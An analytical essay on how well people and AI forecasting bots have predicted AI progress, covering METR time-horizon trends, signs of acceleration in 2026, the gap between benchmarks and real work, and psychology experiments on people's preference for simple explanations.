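| Panel experts, 2025: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | The Clay institute reports a solution by AI or with its substantial help | Probably "no" for 2027, open for 2030, likely "yes" for 2040 |
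| Metaculus, 2026: December 2035 | An AI working independently solves one, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Open |
| Leading forecasters, summer 2026: 5% for 2026 | AI solves one in 2026 | Happened |

The Metaculus row comes from *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which had only 17 forecasters. Whoever resolves the question will have to decide how much human direction "independently" allows. The Riemann hypothesis may not count, since a mathematician worked on it with Claude.

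In their written reasons, many of the panel's experts who gave low probabilities cited the two-year rule. Others argued that language models could not make the deep conceptual advances such problems require, and one wrote that current AI did not seem capable of this sort of creative work at all. The 2040 forecasts help separate the two groups, because a two-year delay is no obstacle over fifteen years. A quarter of the experts still gave 30% or less for 2040. These experts did doubt what AI could do, and the proofs are strong evidence against their view.

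Many of them argued plausibly that tests were a poor guide to research ability. At least in mathematics, FrontierMath turned out to be a better guide than Todd and one mathematician expected. The mathematician had contrasted an olympiad, where gifted pupils spend an afternoon on problems that known techniques can solve, with problems that can take up a whole career. Todd had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making original discoveries.

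### AI systems as forecasters

If people are bad at predicting AI, AI systems might be able to do it for them. Developers build forecasting bots around language models that search the news, find relevant data and estimate a probability. These bots have improved quickly. The Hindustan Times reported that a bot won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, on 5 September 2026, and that other bots came second and fifth.

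Metaculus runs a stricter comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the best ten bots, who answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' score relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie. The score was −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is far too small to show that the professional team was better, although four of its members individually beat every bot.

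The Forecasting Research Institute has its own continuing test, ForecastBench, which uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In July 2026 it announced that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters. As Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains, this means that the difference between them was too small to detect. (Its author works with a company that builds forecasting bots.)

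AI's parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench was another milestone that arrived early. A few months before, the expert panel had predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Parity falls slightly short of a win, but the public's date now looks far too late. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, reports that many panellists didn't think an AI victory would mean much. The human score dates from 2024 and came from different questions than the AI's, and many of the test's questions concern weather, sport or finance, where there is plenty of data.

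According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's work on the subject, most older claims of parity relied on questions whose outcomes were already known. The outcome may have been in a model's training data, or the model may have found it in a search result with the wrong date. The 2026 results don't have this problem, because the bots made their forecasts before the events.

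These forecasts, however, cover short periods. The Metaculus Cup lasts four months, and good AI forecasters have not existed long enough to be tested properly over several years. Researchers could ask an old model about events after its training cut-off, but nearly all models with an early enough cut-off are much weaker than current ones.

There is some evidence on forecasts of scientific progress, which are closer to forecasts of AI milestones. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. When asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, no model was right more than 53% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The models were much better at choosing which of four methods would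 lead to an advance. GPT-5.4, for example, chose correctly 79% of the time.

All six models also dated the advances too late, by an average of five months for the best and three years for the worst. The test's design may explain part of this, because it includes dates only for advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose ten advances each have a 10% chance of arriving within a year. A sensible forecaster would date all ten later than that. If one did arrive within the year, only that one would be in the test, and the forecaster would look too pessimistic. The models were also ordinary ones, without the specialised software that the tournament winners used.

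The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that the best forecasting bots, like the best human forecasters, have underestimated AI's progress every year. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog that instructing a bot to assume fast progress doesn't fix this. The bot raises all its estimates for AI without working out what the assumption implies.

### How much these misses prove

Counting the misses overstates the evidence that AI forecasts are always too late and that everyone should predict earlier dates. The main reason is that the misses are not independent, since the same better models raise scores in mathematics, programming and reading comprehension together.

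In 2022, superforecasters gave four AI outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening was about one in 32,000, so the probabilities were almost certainly badly wrong. But if one cause drove all four, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, or one in 43, which would be ordinary bad luck. Some experts whom Astral Codex Ten consulted take roughly this second view. They suggest treating the years from 2022 to 2026 as one large failure and expecting forecasts to do better later.

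This defence works better for the tournament than for the panel. People forecasting in 2022 could not have foreseen ChatGPT's success, and that one surprise could have made all their forecasts wrong. The panellists who expected a score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro had already seen three years of such surprises, yet AI passed their figure within weeks. Repeating an error after seeing its results is stronger evidence of bias than making several related errors at once.

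Scoring forecasts before their target dates also exaggerates the bias toward slow predictions. If AI reaches a milestone in 2026, a forecast of 2030 was too slow, but nobody can show that a 2030 forecast was too fast until 2030 is over. The panel's FrontierMath forecast and the researchers' 2054 date already count as misses, while forecasts for those years that are far too optimistic can't yet be marked wrong. It is fairer to look only at questions whose fixed deadlines have passed, such as the tournament's three benchmark questions and the AI Digest survey. Forecasters were too slow on all three of the tournament's benchmarks, but AI Digest's respondents showed no clear bias. This suggests that the error depends on the forecaster at least as much as on AI.

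Nearly all the questions that have come due also concern tests or easily counted quantities, because people can settle such questions within a few years. None concerns a machine doing a whole job. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. A forecaster who had used benchmark scores to predict the economy would have done worse than one who ignored them, though the effects may only be delayed, as they were with electricity.

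## Extrapolating trends in AI performance

In the 2022 tournament, extending the current trend gave better forecasts than individual people did, which is a reason to try the same method on harder milestones. But general tasks have no measure as convenient as playing strength was for chess. For ordinary technologies, researchers have used long records of costs to work out how far wrong a trend usually goes.

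### How fast the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. The drift is the average change per year. The walk is random because each year also brings a surprise, and the next year starts from wherever that surprise left the cost:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift and n is the year's surprise. A forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes, then extends it t years ahead. The variance of the forecast's error (the average squared miss) is roughly

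K²(t + t²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly surprises. The first term, K²t, comes from t future surprises that nobody can foresee. The second comes from misjudging the drift. An average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake every year, so after t years its variance is t² times as large. The two terms are equal when t = m. Someone with seven years of data who forecasts more than seven years ahead should therefore worry more about having the wrong rate than about future surprises.

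Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by using data available at many past dates to forecast later progress in 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on only six years of data, reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This seems to be because years of fast progress tend to follow one another, as do years of slow progress, so deviations from the trend cancel out more slowly than independent ones would. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no clear bias. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though there were fewer data.

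Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels shows how much it matters to correct for runs of good and bad years. Over 33 yearly changes, prices had fallen by about 10% a year, and the yearly changes in the logarithm of the price had a standard deviation of K = 0.15. Extending the trend from 2013 to 2030 lowers the logarithm of the price by 1.7, a fall of about 82%. The simple formula, which treats yearly changes as independent, gives a variance of 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33) = 0.58, or a standard deviation of 0.76. The chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 is then about 1%. With the correction, Farmer and Lafond put it at about 5%.

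Béla Nagy and colleagues had earlier compared several formulas on similar data. Under the general form of Moore's law, costs change by a steady percentage each year, whereas under Wright's law they fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. According to the abstract that *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes, Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law was close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so getting the same forecast from both adds little evidence that it is right.

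These results probably overstate the method's accuracy. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically clear improvement over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to drop. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improved faster did so less steadily. On a logarithmic scale, transistor costs fell about 25 times as fast as the cost of milk, and their yearly departures from the trend were about twelve times as large. AI has improved very fast, so forecasts that extrapolate its trends may well have large errors too.

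### A scale that lasts longer than one test

AI researchers have no unit that keeps roughly the same meaning from year to year, as an inflation-adjusted dollar does in cost records, because most benchmarks are useful for only a short time. ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar, game-like environments, is an extreme case. When the ARC Prize foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment while leading AI systems scored under 1%, so there was no trend to extend. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, which left no room for improvement on the adapted setup.

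METR's time horizon avoids this problem by measuring tasks in human working time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) first timed people with relevant expertise on three sets of tasks. They needed three because no single set was easy enough for the weakest models and hard enough for the strongest, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The shortest tasks take a software developer one to 30 seconds, while the longest set includes machine-learning problems that experts get eight hours to work on.

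AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve for each system showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. The curve assumes that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor. Suppose a system succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of five-hour tasks. Making the tasks five times longer has cut its odds from 4:1 to 1:1. At 25 hours, the odds would fall to 1:4, a success rate of 20%. These task lengths are not the time the AI takes, which may be a few minutes.

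In the 2025 paper, the best models, such as OpenAI's o3, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues predicted that if the trend continued and carried over to real software work, AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

A 50% success rate is not enough for most jobs. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simple model in which an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task's length. Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An AI that completed half of all month-long tasks would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about two and a half hours. A forecaster who predicts when AI will "do a month's work" therefore has to specify the success rate.

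### From an hour and a half to a month

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to longer tasks and counts a working month as 167 hours. METR's longest 80% horizon in April 2026 was 1.5 hours. A working month is 111 times as long, so the horizon must double 6.8 times (log₂ 111) to reach it. This will take 27 months, until around July 2028, if the horizon doubles every four months, or 48 months, until April 2030, if it doubles every seven.

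The starting point affects the forecast less than the doubling time does. METR's May result for Mythos was about twice as long as the earlier starting point, so the forecast needs about one fewer doubling. The two dates become April 2028 and September 2029, which are still 17 months apart.

There is good evidence for a doubling time shorter than seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's updated estimates, puts it at about 3.5 months for recent models, which would make the horizon grow roughly tenfold each year. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives some of the measurements behind such estimates. The 50% horizon was 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). It doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every three and a half months from o1 to Opus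 4.6.

However, using only the recent data increases the expected error of a forecast. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, a forecast five years ahead has an error variance of about 8.6K² with seven years of data and 17.5K², about twice as much, with two. The formula assumes that the underlying rate stays the same, so it can't be used to tell whether the rate has changed. If it has, the longer record gives a more precise estimate, but of a rate that no longer applies.

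The latest measurements are also the least certain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks METR had. The doubling time since o1 would be nearly five months if the true figure were 5 hours, and about two months if it were 66. METR (2026) had already increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, but only from 14 to 31. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule of excluding models with 50% horizons above 16 hours when fitting a trend. Forecasters who follow this rule lose data on the newest and strongest models, which they most need to judge whether the trend is continuing.

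Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relation between task length and difficulty. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

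This does not explain the recent speed-up, because AI systems crossed most of the easy stretch between the releases of GPT-4 and o1, when the horizon was doubling about every six months. The faster doubling came afterwards, on tasks where extra length does make a difference.

The trend could also become steeper. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports a common argument that an AI able to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. If so, the doublings in task length from a week to a month would come faster than the earlier ones. This is plausible for planning, but some long projects are hard because they require knowledge the AI lacks, or because the goal changes halfway through. This argument and Nguyen and Fithian's result are both reasons to distrust a straight-line extrapolation, though the argument is so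 far mostly a prediction about tasks longer than METR can test.

### Signs of faster progress in 2026

Other measures also suggest that AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

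In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff had spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and had interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into an index. Since October 2025, its models' scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

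Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to passages from the report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The missing parts include METR's analysis of what might slow progress and some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That may be true, but readers still have to rely on the index and trust METR's conclusions.

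Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors. OpenAI's models show a much smaller change. They have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's index, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. About five points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so these rates imply doubling times of 3.7 and 4.3 months.

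METR's other November report, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used figures on how badly models predict text or code they have not seen. Pretraining loss measures this before developers train a model for particular uses. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the company's internal record, in which the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025.

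The sevenfold figure is so high partly because the loss hardly changed in the earlier period. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it was almost the same for GPT-4 and for GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. During those years AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad, mostly because of training done after the stage that the loss measures. Someone who extrapolated the loss in 2025 would have expected AI to stagnate. OpenAI also measured the loss on only a small amount of text, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, worries that the shape of the curve may come from the way OpenAI measured it.

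Even a reliable trend in loss would not show when a particular ability will appear. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI's models began producing major mathematical results after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.7 and 0.68, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be.

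Whether the faster pace lasts depends on its cause. If companies have spent more, progress may slow when spending does. If AI is doing more of the research, each improvement could help produce the next. METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used to train its models. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. OpenAI, by contrast, attributes its own falling loss mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also find that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic.

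People close to the subject had not predicted this result. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that such trends greatly overstate what AI can do outside tests. From records of how AI performs on employees' own tasks, he finds an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tools and impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates that convert benchmark scores into METR's time horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario had already predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, and its curve is more than 100 times too high by this standard.

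A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the horizon for real work grows as fast as METR's, it will reach each task length 20 months after METR's does at a four-month doubling time, or 35 months after at a seven-month one. Starting from Naam's 16 minutes in October 2026, AI would reach month-long tasks in late 2029 at the faster rate or early 2032 at the slower one.

Part of the gap also comes from how METR measures time. It defines a task's length as the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field can be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers are specialists in their own work, so allowing for the full factor of ten would reduce the gap to about threefold. The 33-fold figure also depends on a conversion from another index, because METR's tasks can no longer measure the strongest models well. The longest 80% horizon METR had measured directly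 by May was 3 hours and 6 minutes, about 12 times Naam's figure, though that was for an older model.

Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, allows a rough check. The first two rows of the table give the estimated share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help. The other two rows come from drawing a METR-style curve through those shares, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

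| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these numbers, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, roughly in line with METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% figures are uncertain because each comes from extrapolating a curve with only two points to well below two hours, but the October figure agrees with Naam's. So he may be right about reliable performance even though the 50% horizon on real work is growing quickly.

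Vague requests could explain the poor progress at 80%, even if AI is reliable on short tasks. If 15% of requests are too vague for anyone to complete, an agent that succeeds on 90% of the rest completes only 76.5% overall, and appears unable to reach 80% on tasks of any length. Naam adjusted for this, but nobody knows exactly how large the adjustment should be. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to hand over. The table overstates progress if they shifted to easier tasks and understates it if they shifted to more ambitious ones.

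Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. A project that needed one task of each kind would be completed without help only about 7% of the time if the outcomes were independent (0.79 × 0.35 × 0.25), and at most 25% of the time if they were not. A single time horizon does not show these differences, which matter most for general tasks. METR's tasks also include no physical work.

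METR itself has published much of the evidence for such doubts. In one study in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects judged AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, and would have rejected roughly half. In July, METR (2026) also warned that benchmarks of AI research often use problems unlike those at the leading companies, so an AI might do well on textbook versions without being able to improve a highly optimised system. Lee adds that tasks at work often involve other people, who may disagree about whether the result is good.

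Measures of success also differ in whether they allow human help. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in September that more than half of the successful tasks in its four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention. AI is therefore useful for such tasks well before it can do them alone, and someone forecasting when companies will benefit may care more about success with human help than about unaided success.

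A longer time horizon also does not translate directly into faster work. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR (2025) found that experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it made them faster. In later data, METR (2026) found that newer models do speed developers up. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR found that the company as a whole was improving its models only about twice as fast. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to run.

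## Experiments on why people prefer simple explanations

Someone who expects benchmark gains to carry over directly to whole jobs is explaining progress by a single cause. Psychologists have tested whether people generally favour such explanations, mostly by asking them to explain an illness or an everyday event. In some experiments people choose the simple explanation even when the evidence favours a more complicated one, but in others they prefer the complicated explanation.

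### One disease or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo asked university students to imagine that they were doctors on a planet called Zorg. Their patient, an alien named Treda, has purple spots and sore "minttels", an invented body part. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease causes only the soreness, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. The students chose the most satisfying explanation for Treda's symptoms.

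In the first experiment, with 48 students, half were not told how common the diseases were, and 96% of them chose the single disease. The other half chose between two diseases that each cause both symptoms, and 92% picked the more common one. Both choices were reasonable. If all the diseases are about equally rare, an alien is more likely to have one than two.

The next experiment put simplicity and probability in conflict. Lombrozo told 144 students how many of Zorg's 750 aliens had each disease. Tritchet's always affected 50 aliens, while the figures for the other two diseases differed across eight groups of 18 students. In one version, 268 aliens had Morad's and 280 had a Humel infection. If aliens catch these independently, about 100 have both (268 × 280 / 750), so having both is twice as likely as having Tritchet's to explain the symptoms. In the most extreme version, it is ten times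 as likely.

A third experiment, with 108 students, repeated four of these versions on a computer that showed individual aliens testing positive or negative instead of giving totals. The table compares how many students chose the single disease with the share who would have done so if they had chosen each explanation in proportion to its probability, as people often do in experiments.

| Odds, one disease : two diseases | If choices matched the odds | Written version | Computer version |
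|---|---|---|---|
| 15 : 1 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 9 : 10 | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| 1 : 2 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 1 : 10 | 9% | 39% | 41% |

The students took the odds into account, but they favored the one-disease explanation. In the written version, two diseases had to be about four times as likely as one before students were equally likely to choose either explanation. In the computer version, two diseases had to be about twice as likely. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this bias. In the written version, 69% of students correctly solved a separate problem that required the same multiplication, and they were hardly more likely than the others to choose two diseases.

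The computer version also tested how well students remembered the frequency of each disease. Of the 75 aliens tested for Tritchet's, five (about 7%) had it. When having two other diseases was twice as likely as having Tritchet's, students who chose Tritchet's anyway remembered its frequency as 19% on average, while the rest remembered 8%. When having the two diseases was ten times as likely, the figures were 29% and 10%. The students did not inflate the frequency of the other diseases like this. Perhaps some misremembered first and chose accordingly, but Lombrozo thinks the choice came first, because those who chose Tritchet's did not inflate its frequency in the versions where it was a reasonable choice. If forecasters' memories are distorted in the same way, a favourite explanation will look better than it is when they check it against the evidence they remember.

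The preference disappeared in one condition of the fourth experiment, which had 48 students. Half of them learned that 50 aliens had Tritchet's and that about 73 had both of the other diseases. Only 17% of this group chose Tritchet's, compared with 61% of the earlier students who had the same odds but not the combined figure. The other half did not get the combined figure but had to choose the "most likely" explanation instead of the most satisfying one, and 46% still chose Tritchet's. These percentages are rough because each group had only 24 students, but the combined figure clearly made a large difference. Technology forecasters seldom have such a figure, since nobody can look up how often two particular advances have arrived in the same decade.

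### Fewer causes or fewer unexplained causes

A single disease is the simpler explanation for Treda in two ways. It involves fewer causes and leaves fewer of them unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017) separated these two kinds of simplicity in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*. Suppose a patient is tired because of insomnia and losing weight because of a poor appetite. The insomnia and poor appetite may have developed separately, or depression may have caused both. The explanation with depression involves three conditions instead of two, but leaves only one unexplained.

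In a version of this case involving aliens, 83% of participants chose the explanation with three diseases and one unexplained cause. In another version, both explanations had one unexplained cause, and the extra disease only made the chain longer. Participants split almost evenly, with 44% choosing the longer chain. Only 36 people passed the reading checks for this experiment, but the pattern held in a larger one with 291 people. People seem to count unexplained causes and pay little attention to how many steps follow.

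In the larger experiment, participants saw 120 aliens and the combination of diseases each one had. They still chose a single cause more often than the frequencies warranted, even when separate causes were three times as common. Seeing the combinations evidently did not remove this preference, although reading the combined total had removed it for most of Lombrozo's students.

### When one cause really is likelier

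A preference for simplicity is often correct. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, give the example of a plane crash. Either the landing system failed, or the wings and the engine both did. If each part has a one in 1,000 chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance of the double failure is one in a million. If a crash would be certain in both cases, the single failure is 1,000 times as likely to be the explanation.

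More evidence can reverse this. Bayes' rule for comparing two explanations is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable each explanation makes the evidence. Suppose witnesses saw black smoke coming from the engine before the crash. A failed landing system would produce a crash with smoke only once in 10,000 cases, while the double failure would always produce a crash with smoke. The prior odds of 1,000 to 1 for the single failure become 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 to 10, so the double failure is now ten times as likely.

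The example also assumes that the failures are independent. If a broken wing usually damages the engine, two failures are not much rarer than one. Similarly, if one general method produces all ten abilities a job might require, an AI having all ten is not much less likely than it having one.

How common each cause is also matters. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo describe an antique clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems, worn gears cause only the slowness, and a winding fault causes only the skipping. The table compares two explanations that each account for both problems, assuming the faults are independent and equally common.

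| Share of clocks with each fault | Spring-plugs, but neither other fault | Gears and winding, but not spring-plugs | Likelier explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8% | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2% | one fault, 4 to 1 |
| 80% | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8% | two faults, 4 to 1 |

When faults are common, it is unusual for a clock to lack one, and the one-fault explanation requires two faults to be absent. In three studies with 982 people in total, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found that participants tended to ignore these absences, even though the explanations mentioned them. As a result, participants favoured the single cause more than the figures justified. They favoured it less when the researchers made the absences harder to ignore, for example by making them necessary for the effects.

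Progress in AI may resemble the clocks with common faults. Computing power, training methods and spending have all been changing at once, so crediting only one of them means assuming that the others made no difference.

### A shortcut for probability

People might favour simple explanations because they use simplicity to guess how probable an explanation is, or for other reasons. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, found evidence of both. They ran two studies with 233 adults each, using diseases like Treda's. Some participants rated how probable each explanation was on a 100-point scale, and others rated how satisfying it was.

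In the first study, participants also estimated how common each disease or pair of diseases was, and how likely it was to produce the symptoms. They gave the single disease higher estimates for both, which explains part of their preference for it. But after the researchers adjusted for these estimates, the single disease still scored about 28 points higher for both probability and satisfaction.

In the second study, the researchers gave participants the figures, taken from the first group's estimates. The adjusted gap in probability ratings fell to 13 points, but the gap in satisfaction ratings, at 24 points, was not clearly different from before. So people seem to rely on simplicity partly because the calculation is difficult, and they rely on it less when they have the numbers. They also find simple explanations satisfying for reasons that have little to do with how probable those explanations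 are. A forecast may therefore appeal to readers partly because it is simple, even if they have all the relevant figures.

### When people prefer complexity

Outside experiments about alien diseases, people often like explanations with more causes. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) discusses experiments by Zemla and colleagues (2017) that began with real explanations from Reddit. Readers rated the more complex explanations as better, and ratings also rose with the number of separate causes.

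Zemla and colleagues then tested this in a more controlled experiment. They asked 90 people to rate answers to questions such as why China's population wasn't falling after 35 years of a one-child policy. One answer was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural families. Another was that people were living longer and wealthier couples could pay the fines. A third combined the two. Across six questions, 75 of the 90 participants rated the combined answers higher on average than the single ones.

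The joined answer can't be more probable than either half, because it is true only if both halves are. But participants were judging whether it was a good answer, not which causes were real. Several causes can also contribute to a country's population growth, while a single disease was enough to explain all of Treda's symptoms. Participants may have assumed that every cause they read about was real. At least one claim was doubtful, because China's death rate had risen slightly since the policy began.

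Lim and Oppenheimer proposed that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event. In one study, 286 people read about events such as a university having a great year. Some read one detail about the event and others read three. Those who read three expected a satisfying explanation to be more complex (5.6 versus 5.0 on a nine-point scale). When 201 other people wrote their own explanations, independent raters judged those for the more detailed events to be about half a point more complex on a ten-point scale. The writers elaborated more on these events but named almost the same number of causes in both cases (1.29 and 1.26 on average).

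Another 523 people rated some of these written explanations. Each extra point of complexity raised satisfaction by 0.52 points for the detailed events and by 0.24 points for the simple ones. People generally preferred more complex explanations, especially for complex events. If they had only wanted an explanation to be as complex as the event, extra complexity should eventually have made explanations of simple events less satisfying. A last study with 253 people kept the number of details the same but made some events a mixture of good and bad news. People again expected the mixed events to need more complex explanations, by about half a point. These effects are consistent but small.

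Johnson and colleagues explain the conflicting results with two opposing rules of thumb. People treat a simple explanation as more likely before they consider the evidence, but they expect a complex one to fit the evidence better. In their first study, they asked some participants whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have one particular disease or two others. On a scale from −5 (one disease) to 5 (two diseases), the average answer was −2.2. Other participants judged whether an elf with the one disease or an elf with the other two was more likely to develop a given pair of symptoms. Their average answer was 1.4, in favour of the elf with two diseases.

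Participants in Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's 2022 study gave the opposite answer to that last question. They expected the single disease to be more likely to produce the symptoms. The researchers later reproduced both results and traced the difference partly to wording, which affected whether people thought the symptoms occurred independently. The evidence that people expect complex explanations to fit better is therefore weaker than the evidence that they consider simple ones more likely to begin with.

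Johnson and colleagues tested other topics, including volleyball teams, ultraviolet waves and robots. The table shows the average preference for the simple explanation among 390 people, where 0 means no preference and 5 means the strongest possible.

| Subject | Causes always produce their effects | Causes sometimes produce their effects |
|---|---|---|
| Physical systems | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Living things | 2.6 | 2.2 |
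| Man-made objects | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Social situations | 1.8 | 1.2 |

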